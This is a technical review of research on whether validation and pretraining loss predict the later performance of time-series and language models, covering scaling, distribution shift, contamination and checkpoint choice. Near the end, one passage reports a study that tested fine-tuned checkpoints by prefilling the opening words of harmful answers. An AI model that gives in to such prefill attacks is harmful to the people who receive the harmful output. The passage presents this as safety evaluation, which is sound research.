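With 11 possible next states and 50 examples, the divergence is 0.10. Doubling the context length gives about 100 examples and halves the divergence to 0.05. Across 500 pairs of systems, the transformer's error in estimating how often the new system visits each state shrank at about this rate as the context grew.

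Counting works on any system, but memorized details of the training system help only on that system. Both lower the in-distribution loss, so a developer can't tell from that loss alone which of them caused an improvement. Counting also doesn't fully make up for an unfamiliar system. The transformer did worse on systems that were less like the one it was trained on, as the correlation of 0.72 in the previous section shows. That correlation was strongest when the divergence between systems was based only on which value follows which, probably because there was too little data to estimate longer patterns.

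### Larger models improve on both kinds of data

A two-layer model trained on one system is a long way from the forecasters that companies actually use. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained transformers with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights (parameters) on 17 billion time points from 39 datasets. They held out 5% of this data for in-distribution tests and used other benchmark datasets for out-of-distribution tests. As the number of parameters $N$ grew, the log loss fell on both roughly as a power law:

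$$L_{\text{ID}} \approx \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad L_{\text{OOD}} \approx \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The two exponents were close, so the out-of-distribution loss was roughly a fixed multiple of the in-distribution loss at every size. Validation loss would then rank the sizes correctly for unfamiliar data too.

More training data had a less consistent effect. It improved log loss more on in-distribution data, but percentage error more on out-of-distribution data. The paper estimates that doubling the training data would reduce percentage error to about 97% of its previous value in-distribution and 90% out-of-distribution.

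These results don't contradict the trade-off that Bao and colleagues found. When comparing model sizes, Yao and colleagues report each model's lowest loss on each test set, and those two minima may come from different checkpoints. Their study shows that a larger model can do better on both kinds of data, but not what happens when a developer picks the checkpoint by in-distribution loss.

In-distribution and out-of-distribution rankings also differed when the candidates had different designs. Yao and colleagues trained versions of Salesforce's Moirai and Amazon's Chronos on the same data as their plain transformers. Moirai did better than a comparable plain transformer on in-distribution data, but the plain transformer overtook it on out-of-distribution data as the models grew. Chronos was slightly ahead of its plain counterpart on in-distribution data and behind it on out-of-distribution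 data. For Chronos, the researchers compared percentage errors because its log loss treats a forecast in the bin next to the correct one as no better than a forecast in a distant bin. Choosing a design by validation score may therefore lead to the wrong choice, even when the score is good enough for choosing a model size.

Work from 2026 points the same way. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, trained more than 120 models on recordings of heartbeats. The models classify recordings instead of forecasting them, but they also read a time series. For each combination of architecture and training method, the researchers fitted

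$$\Delta L_{\text{OOD}} \approx K\,(\Delta L_{\text{ID}})^{\kappa}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss above the floor that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Since $K$ and $\kappa$ are positive, a lower in-distribution loss goes with a lower out-of-distribution loss within each combination. How much lower depends on $\kappa$. Halving the in-distribution excess halves the other when $\kappa = 1$, but reduces it by only 13% when $\kappa = 0.2$. On clinical tasks the models had not trained for, models that learned without diagnostic labels had up to 7.6 times the transfer efficiency of models that learned from labels. Two models with equally good validation results could therefore differ a lot on a new task if they came from different families.

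The choice of training data may not carry over between model designs either. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Moirai and Chronos on 11 kinds of artificial series and tested them on 28 real datasets. Series generated by exponential smoothing, a classical forecasting method, were the second-best training data for Moirai and the worst for Chronos. An equal mixture of all 11 kinds did about as well as the best single kind for Moirai and better than the best single kind for Chronos, so the mixture is a reasonable default for a developer who can't test each kind.

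Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared 21 released models on 23 forecasting tasks and found that extra parameters help more when models are given a longer history. In their fitted formula, ten times as many parameters lower the error by about 3.2% with 2,048 past values and 3.8% with 8,192. They also left out a family of five models, Toto 2.0, and predicted how its error would change with size. Averaged over forecast lengths, the predictions were off by 1.09% and 1.50% at two history lengths. But individual predictions were off by 11.5% on average, far more than the gain from a tenfold increase in size, so the formula is little use for choosing between two similar forecasters. It also doesn't distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar data, so it can't be used to check whether the parallel curves of Yao and colleagues hold for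 today's models.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

Distribution shift can also occur within a single dataset. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two pretrained forecasters, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5, on three California road traffic datasets without further training. Two of the datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, record vehicle speeds every five minutes. The third, LargeST-SD, counts vehicles every 15 minutes. Both models read 512 past values from each sensor and forecast the next 12.

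For each dataset, the researchers compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in another location. They measured each shift mainly by the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of readings. They also ranked the pretrained forecasters against classical methods and networks trained on the traffic data. The rankings included seven models on the speed datasets and six on LargeST-SD.

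| Dataset and shift | Distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% | 0.905 |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% | 0.905 |
| METR-LA, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% | 1.000 |
| PEMS-BAY, weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% | 1.000 |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% | 1.000 |
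| PEMS-BAY, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% | 1.000 |
| LargeST-SD, weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% | 0.333 |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% | 0.867 |
| LargeST-SD, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% | 1.000 |

The distances are in miles per hour for the speed datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for LargeST-SD, so they are comparable only within a dataset. The forecasters did better after the shift in seven of the nine cases. In one of the seven, LargeST-SD with other sensors, they did worse when the researchers grouped the sensors differently. The weekend shift in LargeST-SD had the smallest distance in its dataset, but it raised Chronos-2's error by 29%.

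The model rankings hardly changed in eight of the cases. A tau of 0.905 among seven models means one of the 21 pairs swapped order. But on LargeST-SD weekends, five of the 15 pairs swapped order. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth, and a plain historical average overtook both pretrained forecasters.

The same low tau can accompany a large regret or none, depending on which models are available. A developer choosing between Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average by weekday validation would pick Chronos-2, whose weekend error is 26.14 vehicles per 15 minutes. The historical average has the lowest weekend error of the three, 21.57, so the regret is 4.57, or 21% of the best score. A developer who had also trained Graph WaveNet, a network that combines readings from related sensors, would have had no regret, because it was the best of the six models on both weekdays and weekends,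 with a weekend error of 16.21.

Bishi and colleagues also tried to fix Chronos-2 with an add-on that adjusts the model to each stretch of history. The add-on lowered the quantile loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends. A developer who relied on weekday validation would have adopted it.

Training on weekends made a much larger difference. Graph WaveNet's weekend error was 29.27 after training on a small set of weekdays and 15.35 after training on a set of the same size that included weekends. For the pretrained forecasters, the solution was to choose separate models for weekdays and weekends, using validation data from both. This rule selected Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, lowering the error over the whole test period from 21.70 with Chronos-2 alone to 20.46.

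### Why normalization hides a change of level

A large distance can be harmless because these forecasters normalize their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the history $x$, divides by the standard deviation $s(x)$, forecasts in those units and converts the result back. If $g$ is the network and $z = (x - m(x))/s(x)$ is the normalized history, the forecast is $f(x) = s(x)\,g(z) + m(x)$.

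Now multiply every value in the history by $a > 0$ and add $b$. The forecast changes in exactly the same way:

1. The new mean is $m(ax+b) = a\,m(x) + b$, and the new standard deviation is $s(ax+b) = a\,s(x)$.
2. The normalized history is unchanged, because $\dfrac{ax + b - a\,m(x) - b}{a\,s(x)} = z$.
3. Therefore $f(ax+b) = a\,s(x)\,g(z) + a\,m(x) + b = a f(x) + b$.

If every reading in both the history and the outcome rises by $b = 100$ vehicles, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error stays the same. The Wasserstein distance, however, is 100, and it grows without limit as $b$ increases. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this behavior on the released models. Doubling a real history exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast, and adding 1,000 changed its error by only 0.78%, which they attributed to rounding. TimesFM normalizes slightly differently but has the same property.

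The proof applies only when the history and the outcome change together. A forecast for Saturday morning has a weekday history and a weekend outcome, and normalizing by the weekday history can't remove that difference. In LargeST-SD, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so at 8 a.m. on a Saturday the history goes back only to the start of Monday and excludes the previous weekend. By Sunday it includes Saturday. This may partly explain why Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays and only 2% on Sundays. It can't be the full explanation, because the histories in the other two datasets are even shorter and weekends there were easier to forecast. Shorter histories on LargeST-SD helped little or made the forecasts worse, but the researchers didn't try one long enough to include the previous weekend.

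### Why distance predicts error across systems but not within one deployment

Bao and colleagues found that distance predicted error fairly well in their physics experiment. Bishi and colleagues found no such relation in their traffic study, where the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 over nine shifts (p = 0.20). The two studies measured distance differently. The divergence in the physics experiment compares which value tends to follow which, and these patterns differ greatly between systems. The Wasserstein distance in the traffic study ignores the order of the readings, so randomly shuffling a day's readings would give a distance of zero from the original day, even though the shuffle would destroy the pattern a forecaster needs.

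Within one road network, the volume and predictability of traffic are mostly what change from hour to hour. Normalization removes much of the change in volume. Changes in predictability can make error fall as distance grows, because quiet hours look very different from rush hour but are easier to forecast. The entropy part of the loss, described in the previous section, is lower in quiet hours, so the loss can be lower even if the model's probabilities are no better. When Bishi and colleagues measured the forecasters' errors relative to those of the historical average, which adjusts for some of this difference in difficulty, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

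Normalizing the readings before measuring the distance didn't help either. The correlation was then −0.56, so the change of level can't be the only problem. But nine shifts from one kind of data are too few to rule out a modest relation.

Even the Wasserstein distance can be informative when the datasets are different enough. Bishi and colleagues cite *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity Using Wasserstein Distance* (2025), which found a correlation above 0.60 between the distance and pretrained forecasters' loss across separate datasets. A developer could use the distance as a rough warning that a new dataset is unfamiliar. Scoring the candidate models on each hour or day is a safer way to find out which parts of a dataset will be hard to forecast.

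### Test series that the model has already seen

Testing a forecaster on unfamiliar data requires knowing what it was trained on. This is often unclear for public forecasters, because some developers train on the same public datasets that others use for testing. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the papers behind 22 forecasters. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used to train any of the models. One collection of Australian electricity demand data was used to pretrain two forecasters and to test two others, including TimesFM, on supposedly unseen data.

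Such overlap, called contamination, is easy to miss because datasets circulate under several names and in altered forms. Meyer and colleagues found that a dataset called Elecdemand is part of the Australian electricity data with every value divided by 1,000. The scaled and original values are the same series to a forecaster that normalizes its input, as the proof above shows with $a = 1/1000$ and $b = 0$.

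A model can also benefit from training on a related series that covers the test period, even if it never saw the test series. For example, a model trained on the German stock index through the 2020 crash has learned the shape of that crash, which would help it "forecast" the American index over the same months. It would have no such advantage in real use, when no data from the forecast period exists yet.

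Contamination can distort the choice between candidates because it helps only the models trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding by Meyer and colleagues that an overlap of 0.1% can change the percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points, which is enough to change a ranking.

The same doubt applies to the traffic results. Two of the three datasets appear in the public collection that Moirai was trained on, and Bishi and colleagues could not check whether Chronos-2 or TimesFM had been trained on them. Comparing weekdays with weekends from the same dataset reduces the problem, since a model that had memorized the data would probably have an advantage on both.

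A model can have unusually low loss on a smooth seasonal series it has never seen, so low loss alone doesn't prove contamination. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) instead fine-tunes the model briefly on the suspect data. If its loss falls unusually fast while its weights barely move, compared with models that have not seen the data, this is treated as a sign that the model had already learned it. This can help developers screen a test set, but the researchers had to evaluate the method against published lists of training data, which may be incomplete.

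### Tests on data the models cannot have seen

The surest way to avoid contamination is to test on data that no model could have trained on. *Foundation or Formula?* does this by generating new series from known statistical processes. However, the classical methods in the comparison search families of formulas that include some of those used to generate the series, so the test may favor them.

Another option is to test models on private data. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) used two years of daily electricity use from one home. A network with 49,500 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28, against 4.49 for a fine-tuned TimesFM with about 500 million parameters. But in the paper's zero-shot tests, with the same lengths of history and forecast, another pretrained forecaster, TiRex, had an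 average error of 3.78. On this evidence, the small network was a better choice than TimesFM, but not necessarily better than every pretrained model, and one household is a very small sample.

The third option is to wait for new data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tests six pretrained forecasters on data from 1 January 2026 onwards, alongside four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. The table gives the lowest error in each group, again relative to a seasonal naive forecast on past data.

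| Data | Pretrained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

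Pretrained models ranked first on five of the seven datasets. On electricity, a simple statistical method called Theta ranked first, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, there were no statistically significant differences among the 13 methods. On air quality, a network trained on that dataset came within 1% of the best pretrained model, so such a network is worth including among the candidates when a developer has enough historical data of their own.

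Only five of the six pretrained models came out before the test period began, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six did. Jain and Sen (2026) announced the sixth in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026, eight months into the period. TimesFM-3 was still probably not trained on the test data. Its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives cut-offs of November 2023 for its Wikipedia data and the end of 2022 for its Google search data. Leaving TimesFM-3 out would not change any of the five wins.

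The choice of score mattered as well. The pretrained models were overconfident. On average, the 80% intervals from every one of them contained the outcome less than 80% of the time, and those from the worst contained it only about 71% of the time. Theta's intervals contained it about 89% of the time. Someone who uses the intervals to decide how much stock or spare capacity to hold might reasonably accept a slightly larger average error in exchange for intervals that contain the outcome more often. The test also used only one starting date per dataset, so repeating it from several dates, as in a rolling-origin test, could change the closer results.

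New data can still resemble a model's training data. The pretrained models had their largest advantages on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of the original TimesFM's training data. To check whether this was due to familiarity or to the data being easy to forecast, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared pretrained models with each other on the same series. The TimesFM models ranked ahead of the Chronos models by an average of 0.53 places on Wikipedia data, but by only 0.09 places on everything else. The effect is modest and the evidence relies on only one well-documented training collection, so the TimesFM models may be better at page views for some other reason. If familiarity is the cause, a developer who chose TimesFM for its Wikipedia results would gain little from that advantage on other data.

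## What pretraining loss says about a language model's later performance

A forecasting model predicts future values both in pretraining and in use. A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, but people use it to answer questions, write programs or solve puzzles, often after fine-tuning. A developer who picks a pretrained language model by its loss is therefore using a score on one task to predict performance on another. How well this works depends mostly on how much the candidates' losses differ and why.

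### Models of different sizes on one curve

Pretraining loss has predicted later performance best among models that differ greatly in size or amount of training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on 12 sets of questions, without fine-tuning. Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for all three models, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, meaning that lower loss almost always went with a higher score. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion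 tokens, followed the same pattern.

The relation between loss and score was weaker on harder tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the rank correlation was −0.804, because every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Two candidates with losses of 2.6 and 2.4 would both score at about chance, although the one with the lower loss might be closer to the point where scores begin to rise.

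Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and warn that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable. They used training loss, which stays close to held-out loss only when a model sees most of its text just once.

Developers who run short of new text often repeat the old text or have another model paraphrase it, and both methods can lower validation loss. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether a reduction gained this way helps less on later tasks than one gained from fresh text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. Average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense followed a single curve against validation loss, regardless of the model's size or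 the source of its extra tokens.

These models were too small to answer mathematics and programming questions, so the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers. This probability also followed a single curve, which is less surprising because it and the loss both measure the likelihood of text. The researchers had also picked the learning rate (the size of each training step) and other settings by validation loss, so settings that raise the loss but improve later performance were unlikely to appear on the curve.

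Unlike these two studies, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on worked examples of puzzles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts puzzles and training makes successful attempts more likely. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Similarly, when they pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, longer pretraining went with better results after reinforcement learning.

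Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the share that the best runs used for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. With a large enough total, it was better to stop pretraining early, at a higher loss, and use the rest for reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore a fair way to compare checkpoints only if they will all get the same further training.

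These studies compared models that differed widely. In the chess experiments, for example, the pretraining runs differed by up to a thousandfold in computation. Someone choosing between the last few checkpoints of one run, or between ten settings for a model of fixed size, is comparing models that differ much less.

### The same loss with different internal representations

Two models can have the same loss and still differ in how useful they are for another task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. Their models filled in a hidden token instead of predicting the next one, but the loss has the same formula. They made three kinds of text:

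- Sentences from a random grammar, whose rules split a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. The later task was to identify the grammatical symbol at a given place in the sentence's structure.
- Sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from one position to the next and determines which tokens are likely. The later task was to identify the state at a given position.
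- Text written by OPT, a family of language models, using only its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The later tasks were two standard language tests.

For the grammar, the researchers compared two networks with the same architecture. They trained one normally and deliberately made the other worse at later tasks by adding a training objective that also kept its loss low. They also tested a lookup table that gives the exact probability of every token. They scored each of the three by training a linear classifier on its internal representation, the numbers it computes from a sentence before making a prediction. For the lookup table, they used the probabilities themselves.

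| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged network | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss and the worst results on both tasks. Pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens. The classifier needs a representation from which it can easily extract the grammar, and a model can predict tokens well without one.

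The sabotaged network proves that such a gap can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces one. Liu and colleagues did find smaller gaps between models trained in the usual way. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones were more accurate by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising as training continued after the loss stopped falling.

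Their explanation is that some solutions are flatter than others. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. If we nudge every weight at random, with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss becomes on average about

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A smaller trace means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Both had a loss of 3.20, but the same small nudge would raise the sabotaged network's loss about 2.4 times as much.

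Ordinary training tends towards flat solutions because the weights keep moving even after the average loss has reached its minimum. They keep moving because each step uses a small random batch of text, and text is never fully predictable. These random movements are larger in steep directions. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a simple training algorithm with very small steps, the weights then drift along the set of best solutions towards smaller traces. This would explain why extra training helped without lowering the loss. Larger models can also find flatter solutions, because a large network can represent every solution of a smaller one and many others.

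In the grammar and hidden Markov experiments, the pretraining data and the task data came from the same source, so the change of task was enough to produce the differences without a distribution shift. But the theory applies only to models that have nearly reached the lowest possible loss, and Du and colleagues object that real language models are far from that point. They also object that Liu and colleagues trained their models further on each task, whereas Du and colleagues only prompted theirs.

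### Fifty variants of a one-billion-parameter model

A more realistic test is to keep the model's size fixed, vary how it is trained, and fine-tune every version. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, each time on 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in learning rate, text mixture and training objective, which was to predict the next token, fill in missing stretches of text, or do both.

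The researchers fine-tuned all the variants for three uses: commonsense questions, questions with a retrieved document, and questions the model must answer from memory. They then checked how often a measurement made before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant would do better afterwards, across all 1,225 pairs of variants. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense | With a document | From memory |
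|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Prompted score, common sense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Prompted score, with a document | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Prompted score, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Perplexity picked the wrong variant in 62% to 67% of pairs, so choosing the variant with higher perplexity would have been right more often. The best substitute was the model's score on new questions after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. Scores from prompts that included documents predicted performance in all three final uses fairly well, but scores from prompts that asked for answers from memory were worse than guessing, even for predicting performance after fine-tuning on the same kind of question.

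This result is partly due to differences in the variants' training objectives. A variant trained only to fill in missing spans of text has not been trained to predict the next token, so its perplexity is poor, but it may still perform well after fine-tuning. The variant with the highest perplexity of the 50 was trained this way, and it had the best commonsense score, 75.4%. Few developers would use next-token perplexity to compare models trained on such different objectives.

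The published results for individual variants show that the objectives can't be the whole explanation. Five variants had the same objective (next-token prediction) and the same text, and differed only in learning rate. Perplexity got worse as the learning rate rose, by about 2% from the lowest rate to the highest. Yet the variant with the lowest perplexity had the worst score on both common sense and questions with a document. Choosing it would have meant a regret of about 1.2 percentage points on each. The researchers tried the same five learning rates with each of seven objectives, and in five of the seven groups, the variant with the lowest perplexity had the worst commonsense score.

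These results warrant some caution. The variants trained on a text collection called SlimPajama, but the researchers measured perplexity on another, the Pile. A higher learning rate moves a model further from its starting point, which may have made it worse on the Pile while helping it learn from SlimPajama. The learning rates might therefore have ranked differently on held-out SlimPajama text. A later section discusses changing the validation text. The published results also contain two pairs of variants with identical numbers throughout, and one variant scored 0.15% when answering from memory, while the others scored at least 34.9%. A few of the comparisons are therefore unreliable, but too few to explain an error rate above 60%.

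Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five measurements. On variants it hadn't seen, it picked the better of two about 73% to 75% of the time. It was right in about 90% of cases when the two variants' final performance differed widely, but did no better than guessing when it was close. The classifier is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making a final choice. A developer who kept the top seven or eight variants in its ranking would always have kept the best one, and could then fine-tune only those. Perplexity picked the better variant less often as the performance gap grew, whereas a merely noisy measure would be expected to pick it more often.

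### Weight decay and the length of pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with the same training objective but different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A common default is 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The table shows which of the weight decay values they tried gave the lowest validation loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning.

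| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay by loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing by loss gave too little weight decay in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the researchers tried only three values.

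Three models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, had validation losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on five common benchmarks fell as loss rose, from 61% to 60% to 56%. But after fine-tuning on the reasoning datasets, the two models with higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. Loss was a good guide to how well the models performed before fine-tuning, but not to how well they would learn something new.

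Han and colleagues call this ability to learn "plasticity", and they suggest why weight decay might improve it. When models were trained with more weight decay, a linear classifier could more easily tell a text's topic, or whether a review was positive, from their internal representations. This fits the lookup table result, where the predictions were perfect but the representation was little use for other tasks. The researchers note that the link is only a correlation. Weight decay also changed other things, such as how closely the models fitted their training text.

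The study's results come from groups of at most ten models, and the group trained longest had only four. Within each group, models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning, partly because extreme settings worsened both loss and performance. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues say that for very large models trained for a long time, the benefit of a clearly lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

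Longer pretraining can similarly hurt later performance. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Shen and colleagues found that their mathematics model kept benefiting from more pretraining, but both results could be right, because that model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 or more for the OLMo checkpoints.

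In the chemical language models from the first section, predictions also got worse on most tasks as pretraining went on. Sagawa and Kojima froze those models after pretraining, so the problem was the representation, not the model's ability to change.

### Sudden changes between neighbouring checkpoints

The checkpoints of a single run may differ much more than we would expect from their losses. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers have released all their training data and intermediate checkpoints. They wrote small tests, or probes, in which following a shallow pattern gives one answer and doing the actual task gives another.

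One probe gives the model 32 easy, solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved one such as 68 − 62. The correct answer is 6, but a model that continues the pattern answers 33. OLMo3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss looked stable throughout, and each interval added less than 1% to the text it had been trained on.

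Other probes gave similar results. In one, the solved examples label positive film reviews as negative and vice versa, and the model has to follow the reversed labels. Another uses trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first. In a third, the prompt gives 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life without his name, and the model answers as that person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B gave the right name about 90% of the time. On questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

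An accuracy that falls from 81% to 0% and recovers looks like a measurement error, so Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- **Too few questions.** The sums probe has 494 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points at 81% accuracy. The researchers also averaged the results over four random selections of solved examples.
- **A general fault in some checkpoints.** Scores on ten common datasets, presented in the same way but without a misleading pattern, stayed steady throughout pretraining.
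- **Badly formatted answers.** For every probe except the one about historical figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one, so the model didn't have to write anything.
- **A small change that tips many answers at once.** If the two answers had almost equal probabilities, a slight change could turn 81% into 0%. But the difference between the probabilities also swung widely.
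- **The effect of a single training step.** The researchers took one more step from saved checkpoints, even with a very large learning rate, and the probabilities hardly changed.

Developers often average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out random variation late in training. When Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints, the swings on the counting probes became smaller but didn't disappear. Averaging therefore reduces the risk of picking a bad checkpoint but doesn't eliminate it.

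The researchers' explanation is that shallow habits and more general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small test, they selected text from the original run that had favoured either copying the pattern or doing the sum, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each selection. On the sums probe, the model settled into the behaviour that the selected text favoured, whereas with randomly chosen text it kept switching. This supports the explanation, but only for one probe and one model.

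### Choosing a checkpoint with small probes

Probes might reveal these changes when loss doesn't. They take little compute, because a developer only has to prompt each checkpoint, not fine-tune it. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B. The one from 4.5 trillion tokens did consistently well on their probes, and the one from 4.9 trillion did consistently badly. After fine-tuning both on mathematics, they tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

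They also fine-tuned both checkpoints as general assistants, with a small amount of safety training, and then tried to get harmful answers from them by writing the first words of such an answer. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of these attacks and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than several neighbouring checkpoints and the final checkpoint of the run, so someone who always kept the last checkpoint would not have chosen it.

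The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of checkpoints. Wen and colleagues chose two extremes from a single run, so their result shows that a very good probe score can go with better performance later. It doesn't show that probes would rank twenty ordinary checkpoints correctly, and the study reports no rank correlation or regret for choosing among them.

GPQA is also a small test, with 448 questions in its main set and 198 in a harder subset. If each model answered every question once, the difference of 6.5 percentage points would have a standard error of roughly 3 points on the main set and 5 on the subset, so it could be partly luck. The difference of 32 points in resistance to attacks is harder to attribute to luck, but both results depend on the same pair of checkpoints, and another fine-tuning run might have given different numbers. A convincing test would choose checkpoints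 by their probe scores in several new runs, fine-tune each one more than once, and compare the results with those of the last checkpoint.

Choosing probes is also difficult because their results often conflict. Across OLMo3's checkpoints, reversed-label scores on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43. The correlation was close to zero between film reviews and news-style topics such as business and science. It was high only between differently worded versions of the same probe. Results were more consistent in larger models, but a checkpoint that does well on one probe may still do badly on another. A probe can also be too hard to be useful. OLMo3-7B, the smaller model, stayed near 0% on a letter-counting probe throughout pretraining, so that probe couldn't distinguish between its checkpoints.

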